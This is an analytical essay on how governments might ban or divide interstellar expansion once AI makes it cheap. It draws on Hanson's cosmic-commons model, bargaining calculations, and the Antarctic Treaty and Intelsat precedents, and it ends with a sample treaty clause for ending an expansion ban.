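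Open competition also protects unpopular aims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, warns that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. For example, a majority content with the solar system could forbid interstellar settlement and lose almost nothing, while people who cared about distant galaxies would lose nearly everything. Under open competition, those people could leave without anyone's permission. If stars proved easy to defend, hundreds of societies might keep their own territory and customs.

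But this assumes that many groups start at roughly equal strength. If one power already controls the Sun or nearly all the rockets, it will take the stars too under open competition, and the world will end up with a central power it never agreed to.

In the newsletter version of its nightwatchman proposal, Forethought points out that even if star systems could easily defend themselves, one could still expand without limit into unclaimed space. Its neighbours might all prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to somebody else.

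### Burning the cosmic commons

The best-known argument against open competition concerns who would win it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a frontier where nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so each system goes to whoever lands first. A colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other stars. The number of new colonies it can expect to found is

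G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey.

If each frontier colony could expect more than one successor, some could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until G, the expected number of successors per colony, fell to one. Each frontier colony would then be spending all it has on seeds, only one of which, on average, would survive to found another colony. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because settlers who stopped to build something lasting would fall behind the descendants of those who kept going.

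Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks, which represent resources that take too long to exploit. These could include most of a star's light and mass. Even on this pessimistic account, the first wave leaves a great deal for slower settlers. A second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume the first had reached, because 0.79³ is about 0.49.

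The model also suggests that frontier settlers would not hurry to leave home. In two cases that Hanson could solve, they do best by waiting until local growth slows, since a colony that is still growing fast can launch far more seeds later. Even determined expansionists would therefore lose very little from a ban on interstellar launches while industry was doubling every year.

All this depends on settlers having varied aims, colonies being free to pursue them, and selection acting over many generations. As Hanson argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg points out that Hanson's settlers take short hops from star to star, whereas with direct flights between galaxies, selection would act over only a few generations.

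### Would a race burn the stars as fuel?

A related worry is that rivals trying to outrun one another would turn much of the universe's matter into fuel. Sandberg tested this by assuming that a civilisation can convert mass perfectly into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its material into probes and burns the rest to launch them, their speed is

v = c × √(1 − f²)

Fast launches consume most of their material. Reaching 96% of light speed requires burning 73% of it, and reaching 99.5% requires burning 90%.

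Probes need very little material compared with what they can reach. One star as heavy as the Sun would supply enough mass and energy to send 54,000 tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of the 10^22 stars that Sandberg counts in the reachable universe. (Sandberg gives a tenth of this mass, apparently because of an arithmetical slip.) By his braking equation, a 54,000-tonne fusion rocket could stop a replicator of about three kilograms, 100 times the mass Armstrong and Sandberg assumed. A race on this scale would use up one star in 10^22. To use up even 1% of the stars, rivals would have to send 10^20 such probes to every star.

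This also weakens the worry about who wins. If keeping up takes so few resources, people who want to build lasting civilisations can match the expansionists' speed and use nearly everything else for what they value, provided they decide to do so and act in time.

Sandberg allows for exceptions. Rivals whose probes already travel at top speed might keep adding launches to improve their chances of winning. They can't use up more resources than they own, so two rivals in one solar system could waste at most a tiny fraction of the prize on their first launches. The waste would become serious if they stopped to seize many stars along the way and used those up too.

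Sandberg cites an argument that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too soon could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. That argument mainly concerns computation, which takes less energy in a colder universe. An owner with a secure claim could wait trillions of years, but one who expected rivals to steal the resources would have to use them now. Sandberg also assumes that an owner would destroy resources rather than let an invader have them. That should deter invaders who want resources, but if it failed, the resources would be gone.

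### Ways to allot shares

Agreeing on a division in advance could avoid most of the waste of a race, but governments would have to decide who gets what. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought asks whether future generations, past generations and digital people should also get equal shares, and says it has no good answers.

| Method | Who gains most | Future people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
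| Equal share per state | Small states and their rulers | Inherit through their state | Depend on a state |
| Equal share per person | Poor and populous countries | Get only what others leave or hold back | Get nothing, or nearly everything if copies count |
| Auction | Whoever is richest on the day | Benefit only if someone invests the proceeds for them | Get what they can pay for, if they may own property |
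| Lottery | Nobody in advance | Need reserved tickets | Need tickets of their own |
| Region of sky | Whoever draws the map | Governments can reserve regions for them | Governments can reserve regions for them |

**Equal shares for states** would be easiest to negotiate, because states sign treaties. But a citizen of Tuvalu would have a claim more than 100,000 times as large as that of a citizen of India, and a dictator could keep the whole national share. Shares based on population would remove the inequality between citizens of different states, but a dictator could still keep a country's share.

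**Equal shares for people** would give each person alive today about 12 stars in our Galaxy. Permanently excluding AI systems could be a serious injustice if they turned out to matter morally. Including them would require a rule about copies, since a system that doubled its number of copies every month would outnumber humanity in under three years. Human cloning raises the same difficulty. One proposal, in the comments on the July 2026 essay *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, is to count all of a person's clones as a single owner. That works for the first day or so, but clones that had lived separate lives for a century could reasonably object.

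**An auction** would raise money that governments could share equally, but the stars would go to the rich. *If stars were given out today* divides the Milky Way's stars in proportion to wealth at the end of 2024. Each star would cost about $4,500, and Elon Musk would get about 100 million. The poorest 39.5% of people, who hold 0.5% of the world's wealth, would get about 500 million in total.

**A lottery** is a poor way to decide who gets anything at all, because nearly everyone could lose. It works much better for deciding who gets which of several equal regions, since nobody could then complain that a rival had chosen the nearest stars.

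A division into **regions of the sky** would be relatively easy to police at launch, because a probe's direction shows whose territory it is heading for. Matter is spread evenly on the largest scales, so equal slices of sky contain roughly equal numbers of galaxies. Nearby, however, the slice facing the centre of the Milky Way would contain much more matter than the others. Regions could also be shells at increasing distances. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* suggests allotting the first 1,000 light years now and each later shell through a future competition or civic process. Based on Barlow's count of nearby stars, the first shell would contain roughly 15 million stars, or about one in 7,000 of the Galaxy's total.

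Governments also have to decide whether owners may sell their claims to space resources. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* responds to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan's epilogue would distribute claims widely and let people trade them for assets on Earth, so the wealthy could end up owning most of space. The essay compares this to Russia after 1991, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It proposes banning all transfers of claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs.

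The danger from trading claims in space is real, but banning all trades would go too far, because people who want different things could no longer exchange their shares. It might be enough to ban sales for money or goods on Earth and still let owners swap one claim in space for another.

### When rivals prefer a deal

Any of these methods needs the strongest powers to accept it. Suppose two powers would otherwise race for everything, one with a 60% chance of winning and the other with 40%, and the race would waste a tenth of the prize. Suppose also that each power values its share in proportion to the square root of the share's size, so four times as much territory is worth only twice as much.

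Suppose each power values a share of the resources at the square root of that share, and a race leaves 90% of the resources, all of which go to the winner. The stronger power has a 60% chance of winning. It gets √0.6, or 0.77, from a 60/40 split and 0.6 × √0.9, or 0.57, from racing. The weaker power gets 0.63 from the split and 0.38 from racing. Both should therefore sign an agreement to split the resources, and the weaker power should sign even if it thinks there is nearly a 40% chance that the stronger will break the agreement and take everything.

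More generally, if value rises as the share to the power a, the smallest share a power should accept is

p^(1/a) × (1 − w)

where p is its chance of winning and w is the fraction the race would waste. A deal is possible only if the two minimums add up to no more than 100%.

| What the powers want or believe | Stronger power's minimum | Weaker power's minimum | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value rises with the square root | 32% | 14% | Yes, easily |
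| Value rises in proportion | 54% | 36% | Yes, but only just |
| Value rises with the square | 70% | 57% | No |
| Square root, but one is sure of winning | 90% | 0% | Only on the winner's terms |
| Square root, but each expects to win with 80% probability | 58% | 58% | No |

A power that is sure of winning would reject a 60/40 split, though it might accept 95% to avoid the waste of a race. A power that needs nearly everything to achieve its aims has a stronger reason to race. If it places no value on getting less than four-fifths of the universe, it would prefer a 60% chance of winning to a guaranteed 60% share. The last row shows that overconfidence can prevent a deal even when both sides are cautious. Sharing accurate information about each other's industry might therefore help negotiations as well as inspections.

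Forethought observes that getting 80% of a very large pie is much more desirable than an 80% chance of getting all of it. That is true for anyone who gets diminishing returns from more territory, but someone who values territory in proportion to its size would be indifferent between the two.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that most people have diminishing returns to power as well as wealth. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. Nobody yet knows who will build the most advanced AI, or where, so nearly everyone would gain from a scheme that works like insurance. Bostrom and colleagues also argue from fairness that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should get a share of the benefits of superintelligence, because she would bear her share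 of the risk.

The argument that ordinary people value additional resources less and less may not apply to governments or to the small groups that could end up in charge. A ruler who wants glory, or who sees every star controlled by others as a disaster, may value the last tenth of the resources as much as the first. The chance of a deal could also shrink as people become richer. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, people who can still gain a lot from ordinary comforts are easy to satisfy in a bargain. Once they have those comforts, they may value further resources in proportion to the amount, without limit.

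### Trade between moral views

If the parties want different things, a deal can do better than dividing everything into similar pieces. Forethought describes one group that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of society and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies. The second would give up about one galaxy in 10 billion, and each would get very nearly the best future it could imagine, even if one group was much smaller than the other.

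Two groups might also find a single use of resources that satisfies both. If one values only bliss and the other mainly values wisdom, they could build a society whose members have both. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent negotiators could find many more such trades than people do, and much more easily.

Groups gain much less from trade when each wants every galaxy for one highly specific purpose, because a galaxy given to one is almost worthless to the other. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

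Threats could also make a divided universe worse than an empty one. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless those who do care hand over their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness. A division would therefore need rules about what owners may do as well as what they own. Those rules would be hard to write. A comment on *AI 2040* at the AI Alignment Forum notes that the plan's supplement on space governance treats even "torture" and "slavery" as hard to define, and suggests superintelligent AI might have to help.

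The other problem is checking that both sides keep their promises. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to produce bliss for Andy in Andromeda, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. From a distance, computers running copies of Earl may look the same as computers producing bliss, so Earl might never know if Andy cheated. Deals in which each side simply keeps to its own territory are easier to verify and would probably have to come first.

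### What holds a division together

An agreed division needs less enforcement than a ban in one respect, because each party has a lawful way to expand and so has less reason to break the agreement. But somebody still has to stop a party that heads for another's territory.

*Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), a message to a mailing list, explains why rules for settlers get harder to enforce after launch. Without property rights, settlers move at the fastest speed they can sustain, so any rule that affects them probably slows them down. A settler who ignores the rules can then get ahead, and the resources needed to catch it grow roughly exponentially with its lead.

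Advanced AI might make such rules more credible. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty between them. Each would have to verify the other's systems by examining how they work internally, which would require much better methods than exist today. If the arrangement worked, neither government could order its own forces to break the treaty.

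*On owning galaxies* doubts that any of this planning makes sense, and attributes the expectation that today's property rights will survive superintelligent AI to "a huge lack of imagination". That is a good reason not to rely on a legal document granting ownership of a galaxy. It is less persuasive against an agreement between powers that can still punish each other, because their claims would rest on their current strength as well as on legal documents.

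### Why a ban only postpones the choice

A ban is easier to agree on than a division because it doesn't require deciding who gets what, but the balance of power on Earth and in the rest of the solar system keeps changing while the ban is in force.

Suppose the stronger power's chance of winning a race rises from 60% to 95% during the ban. If the powers value a share by its square root, the smallest share the stronger power would accept rises from 32% to 81%. The ban would have prevented a race, but the other powers would be left almost as badly off as if they had lost one. A power that expected to pull ahead would also have reason to drag out the talks. A ban is therefore a poor substitute for early bargaining, unless it also restrains growth inside the solar system enough to keep the powers roughly level.

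### A ban followed by a division

Governments could combine a ban with an agreed division by agreeing on shares at the start and keeping the ban in place until they could enforce those shares. They would bargain over the shares while the winner was still uncertain, and postpone questions that need more knowledge, such as who gets which region and what owners may do there.

The two powers could also set aside a large reserve. In the square-root example, they need only 47% of the prize between them to prefer a deal, which leaves up to 53% for other countries, future people and any AI systems that deserve a share. If they put 40% into a reserve and divided the rest 60/40, the stronger power would get 36% and the weaker 24%, and both would still do better than by racing. But if both valued territory in proportion to its size, they could reserve only 10%.

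The reserve could be released in stages. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue*, the AI 2040 supplement raises the idea of releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. People could then correct a bad method of distribution before the next release. But if the intervals kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would not be released for ten billion years, and much of it would be out of reach by then.

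Under this scheme, a party that launched early would forfeit its share. If each party values a share of the resources at the square root of its size, a party promised 36% would gain by cheating only if it had more than a 60% chance of taking everything, assuming it got nothing if it failed. The threat of forfeiture is therefore a fairly strong deterrent before launch, while the others can still act.

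The reserve would be the weakest part, because its future owners couldn't defend it. Two powers that had agreed to leave 40% for everyone else might later find it easy to divide that too. Other countries would need a vote on enforcement and their own access to monitoring data from the start, while the two powers still wanted their signatures.

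## Deciding when claims are settled and the ban ends

Even if governments agreed on shares at the start, they would need a rule for ending the ban, and that rule could fail in two ways. The ban might end before anyone could enforce the shares, and the race would resume between powers that had spent the ban preparing for it. Or the ban might never end, because some groups would want to keep it. The enforcer would lose its role when the ban ended. A power that already controlled most of the Sun's energy might be content to keep everyone else in the solar system, and people who oppose settlement altogether would vote against every proposal to allow it.

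### What each ending rewards

Negotiators compare any offer with what they would get if talks failed. The rule for ending the ban therefore affects who can demand the most, long before the ban ends.

| The ban ends | If talks fail | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The race resumes | Whoever will be strongest on that date |
| When every named party has ratified a treaty | The ban continues | Whoever minds waiting least |
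| When a supermajority votes to end it | The ban continues | A minority that wants to keep the ban |
| Unless a supermajority renews it | The race resumes | A minority that wants to race |
| When people's views stop changing | The ban continues | Whoever can influence the measurement |
| On a fixed date, with a default division | The default applies | Whoever the default favours |

A fixed end date guarantees that the ban is temporary, but it gives a power that expects to pull ahead a reason to stall. If a race would waste a tenth of the territory, a power with a 60% chance of winning can expect 54% of the total on average, so it can insist on that share in a settlement now. If its chance of winning rises to 95% by the ban's last day, it can insist on 85.5% then. This assumes that both sides value territory in proportion to its size.

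New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on its fixed end date of 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported that no binding limits remained and no negotiations on new ones were under way, though CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking. An immediate Cold War-style arms race is unlikely, according to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). Nuclear powers can probably survive a gap between treaties, because each can still deter the other while they talk. But a gap of a few months in an expansion ban could be long enough for someone to launch probes that nobody could recall.

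Requiring a treaty among named parties avoids the gap but gives every party a veto. If each of 26 governments had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, there would be a 26% chance that all of them ratified and a more than 99.9% chance that at least 20 did. Governments influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but vetoes do cause long delays. The body that manages fishing around Antarctica works by consensus, and in 2026 it failed to create a new protected area for the tenth year running (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*).

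A supermajority rule removes the single veto, but its effect depends on whether people are voting to end the ban or to renew it. If ending the ban takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third of the votes can keep it in place forever, which is Hanson's worry about the long reflection. If the ban lapses unless two-thirds vote to renew it, just over a third can restart the race. Weighting the votes can also bring back a single veto. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty by MacAskill that gives the United States 52% of the votes and requires two-thirds for major decisions, so none could pass without American support.

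The ban could also last as long as people are still changing their minds. Researchers would measure how much new evidence and arguments shifted opinion, and the ban would end once the shifts were small. This might suit a ban meant to provide time for moral reflection, but it is a poor test of whether claims are settled, because two groups can both stop changing their minds and still want the same galaxies. It would also be easy to manipulate, since people could prolong the ban by continually announcing new doubts or end it early by suppressing debate. The measurement would be more useful as evidence in a review of the ban than as a trigger for ending it.

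A default division removes much of the reward for stalling. If a 60/40 split takes effect automatically on the last day, the stronger power can't demand 85.5% just because time has passed, as long as others can still enforce the split. But a party that likes the default has no reason to negotiate anything else, so governments should choose a default they could all tolerate permanently.

### How Antarctica froze its claims

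Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1959 all seven signed a treaty with five other countries, printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), which left the claims unsettled. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim or has to recognise another's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

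The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims is the opposite of effective occupation, because a country with ten research stations gets no better title than a country with none. The freeze survived the 1982 war between Argentina and Britain over the Falkland Islands, and no country has called a conference to review the treaty, though any country with a vote has been able to since 1991.

The Antarctic Treaty does reward presence with voting rights. A country that joined after the original signatories can vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. This encourages science and does little harm. In space, a similar rule would give votes to whoever built the most, so a country might expand its industry to gain influence even though it gained no territory.

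Mining was harder to settle. In 1977 the Antarctic Treaty governments urged everyone to hold off on mining while they negotiated rules. In June 1988 they adopted a minerals convention that would have allowed it under strict conditions. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced in May 1989 that his country would not sign, France joined him that August, and the convention never took effect. Governments then negotiated a complete ban on mining in just under a year and adopted it in October 1991.

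A pause was supposed to last until governments agreed on mining rules, but two governments were enough to turn it into a ban with no end date. They had good environmental reasons. But anyone who agreed to a temporary expansion ban in the hope of eventually settling other stars would worry about a similar change of purpose.

### What Article 25 allows

People often say that the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048, but it doesn't. The ban is in Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, also called the Madrid Protocol, which came into force on 14 January 1998. Article 25 sets out how governments can change it:

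1. The countries with votes can change the protocol at any time if they all agree.
2. Once 50 years have passed, any of them can call a review conference. A change there needs the support of most parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991.
3. The change takes effect only after three-quarters of the countries with votes have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.
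4. A change to the mining ban must include a binding regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The ban continues until such a regime is in force.
5. If a change adopted at the conference has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

The last rule shifts some power away from hold-outs. Suppose a conference in 2048 adopted a mining regime and one of the 26 refused to ratify it. The regime could not take effect, but the others could start leaving the ban in 2053. The hold-out would then have to choose between regulated mining and mining by countries that had left the protocol. A country that wants to mine can't use this exit on its own, because at least 20 of the 26 must first vote for a change.

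An expansion ban should not copy the exit. A single refusal could release every party into a race, with no agreement on shares.

### Why the mining ban has held

No country has tried commercial mining in Antarctica. William Muntean argues in CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica* that natural barriers have done much more than the law to prevent it. Ice up to three miles thick covers over 98% of the land. In 2018 a geologist estimated that oil would have to cost more than $200 a barrel to be worth extracting there, and the highest price ever was about $150.

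The law also makes mining in Antarctica difficult. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty freezes claims, so a company could not keep rivals away from a deposit it had found. Inspectors may go anywhere without warning, so it could not keep its operations secret either. American law prohibits Americans from mining there or financing it.

So far, then, hardly anyone has had much to gain by breaking the ban, but that could change. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) suggests that China may take an interest in Antarctic minerals after 2048. The Week's *Valuable minerals under Antarctica’s melting ice could mean a drilling-ban reversal* describes a study projecting that melting will make mining more economically viable over the coming centuries. The study also links a country's interest in mining to whether it claims the land containing the minerals, so the frozen claims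 could start to matter again.

The temptation to break an expansion ban would be strong from the start, because governments would adopt one only if AI had made expansion cheap and very valuable. Governments would also have less time to respond to violations than they do in Antarctica. An Antarctic mine would need a port, an airport and housing for its workers, which would give other governments years to object, and the mine would not double in size every year. Governments could copy Antarctica's freeze on claims and the right to inspect anything at any time. Those rules would make cheating less rewarding and easier to detect, but Antarctica provides little evidence that they would be enough when the resources were worth taking.

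### Commitments that have to be renewed

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that major new laws and institutions should be explicitly temporary. Each would include a clause ending it after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. He worries that AI could make commitments binding indefinitely. He thinks temporary rules are particularly suitable where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as on the use of space resources and the rights of AI systems.

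He quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, since the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that by then most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be dead. The 19-year limit would make less sense if people lived for centuries, but they would still need a chance to correct their mistakes.

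Twenty years could also be much too long. If industry doubled every year, it would grow about a millionfold before the first renewal. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation. If computation grows by a factor of g each year, the time until AI systems have done as much as N years at today's rate would provide is

t = ln(1 + N × ln g) ÷ ln g

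If N = 20 and computation grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the current growth rate for running finished models, the law would expire after 3.2 years. With tenfold annual growth, it would expire after 1.7 years.

Tying the ban's expiry to the amount of computation performed would bring decisions forward when the world was changing quickly. But whoever owned the most chips could make the ban expire sooner by running useless calculations, and others might hide their computation to delay it. It would be safer to let computation trigger a review and leave the ban in force while governments considered the results.

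A more basic problem with a reauthorisation clause is that, although governments can pass most lapsed laws again, renewing an expansion ban would not undo launches made in the meantime. Governments could still use such a clause if other rules on expansion took effect when the ban lapsed.

### How Intelsat replaced its first agreement

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments set it up in 1964 under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966). Article IX required Intelsat's governing committee to submit a report by 1 January 1969 recommending permanent arrangements, and required the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Governments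 were to aim for a permanent agreement by 1 January 1970.

The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, three years after that target. The delay did little damage, because Article XV kept the interim agreement in force until its replacement was ready. The network reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, while governments were still negotiating.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, explains why the United States and European governments accepted temporary terms. The United States had the technology and wanted a quick success in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It got about 60% of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' votes kept it above half. European governments got a promise of new negotiations later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. The permanent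 agreements capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the network away from an American company.

This worked partly because the weaker parties' positions improved over time. American negotiators understood that and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. In a race for space resources, the leader's position might improve instead. Forethought makes a similar point about AI, saying the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects to become more dominant.

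The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, so it couldn't ignore those countries when the interim period ended. A country with self-sufficient industry in space might not need any other country's cooperation.

MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project applies the Intelsat model. It sets up an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes first. The draft, which Forethought describes as work in progress, doesn't specify what would happen if governments missed the deadline. An expansion ban would need to specify this.

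### A sample ending clause

The clause below combines Intelsat's planned replacement, Antarctica's frozen claims and a default division. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. **Talks.** The parties shall begin negotiating a settlement of claims beyond the solar system within one year of signing. They shall hold a review conference every five years, or sooner if the world's computing capacity has grown a hundredfold since the last one.
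2. **Settlement.** The ban ends when three-quarters of the parties, with three-quarters of the parties' combined population at signing, have ratified a settlement. A settlement may not reduce a party's share under the Annex without its consent.
3. **Default.** If no settlement is in force 25 years after signing, the ban ends and the division in the Annex applies. The parties may postpone this date once, for up to ten years, by the majority in paragraph 2.
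4. **Claims.** Nothing that anyone builds, launches or occupies during the ban creates or enlarges a claim. After the ban ends, nobody may take more than their share, and inspections continue.
5. **Reserve.** The Annex sets aside 40% for states that join later, future people and AI systems that gain legal standing. Releasing any of it requires the majority in paragraph 2 and a majority of the states that can't launch spacecraft.
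6. **Forfeiture.** A party that breaks the ban or withdraws loses its share, and the other parties may stop its launches.

The ban would end after 35 years at most. By Ord's figures, a delay that long would shrink the reachable universe by less than one part in 100 million. The rule against taking more than one's share would remain, so the end of the ban would not restart the race. Claims would count as settled once enough governments had ratified a settlement. Anyone could check whether enough had done so, and the enforcer would have no role in deciding whether claims were settled.

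The computing trigger in paragraph 1 would change little if capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, since a hundredfold increase would take about five years anyway. If capacity grew tenfold a year, the trigger would bring a conference every two years.

### Testing the clause

Under the sample clause, no country could block a settlement alone, whereas any of the 26 original countries can block a change to the mining ban under the Madrid Protocol. A hold-out would need allies, and together they would have to make up more than a quarter of the parties or of the population. Even if they blocked the settlement, they would get only the shares they had already accepted in the Annex.

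The clause works less well against a powerful country that rejects the Annex when the time comes. Forfeiting its share would not deter a country that was confident enough of seizing everything. An ending clause can't stop any party from getting that far ahead, so the ban's limits on industry within the solar system would have to.

A country might also refuse to sign. Governments could hold a share for it in the reserve, but it would have no reason to join if the offer never expired. Closing the offer after ten years would put some pressure on it to sign, although a country that expected to win a race might still stay out.

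An expansion ban negotiated by today's leading powers could become outdated if a new power rises, as New START did. That treaty limited only the United States and Russia, while China's arsenal more than doubled in five years to an estimated 600 warheads. RAND reports that the Trump administration wanted a treaty that took this buildup into account, but that Chinese officials were reluctant.

Earlier agreements protected their founders. Intelsat limited the combined votes of later members to 17%, and countries that gained an Antarctic vote after 1991 don't have the individual veto that the original 26 have at a review conference. A small newcomer might accept such terms, but a new power with a one-in-three chance of winning a race that wasted a tenth of the prize would want at least 10% of the prize if it valued territory by the square root of its size, or 30% if it valued territory in proportion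 to its size. The 40% reserve could easily cover a 10% share, but a 30% share would leave only 10% in the reserve for everyone else.

A newcomer's share should depend mostly on its population at signing, so that countries aren't rewarded for building up their industry during the ban. This might not satisfy a small country with a lot of industry.

**AI systems with legal standing.** MacAskill expects governments to start giving AI systems at least some rights soon, such as the right to make contracts, if only because this would be economically useful. He also thinks almost all future beings will very likely be digital (*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*).

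If each AI system counted as a person under the voting rule, a country could win control by copying its AI systems. The clause prevents this by using the population at signing, but it also leaves AI systems without a vote on the settlement or the reserve. Governments decide whether AI systems have legal standing, and they could keep more of the resources for people by refusing it. An independent representative could argue for AI systems during the talks, though governments would still have to agree on who appoints the representative.

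A reserve for AI systems as a group would avoid rewarding whoever made the most copies. It might still be far too small if nearly everyone in the future were digital. Governments could release the reserve slowly while they learned which systems mattered morally, but they would need a deadline for releasing all of it too. Otherwise, the countries guarding it could keep it closed forever.
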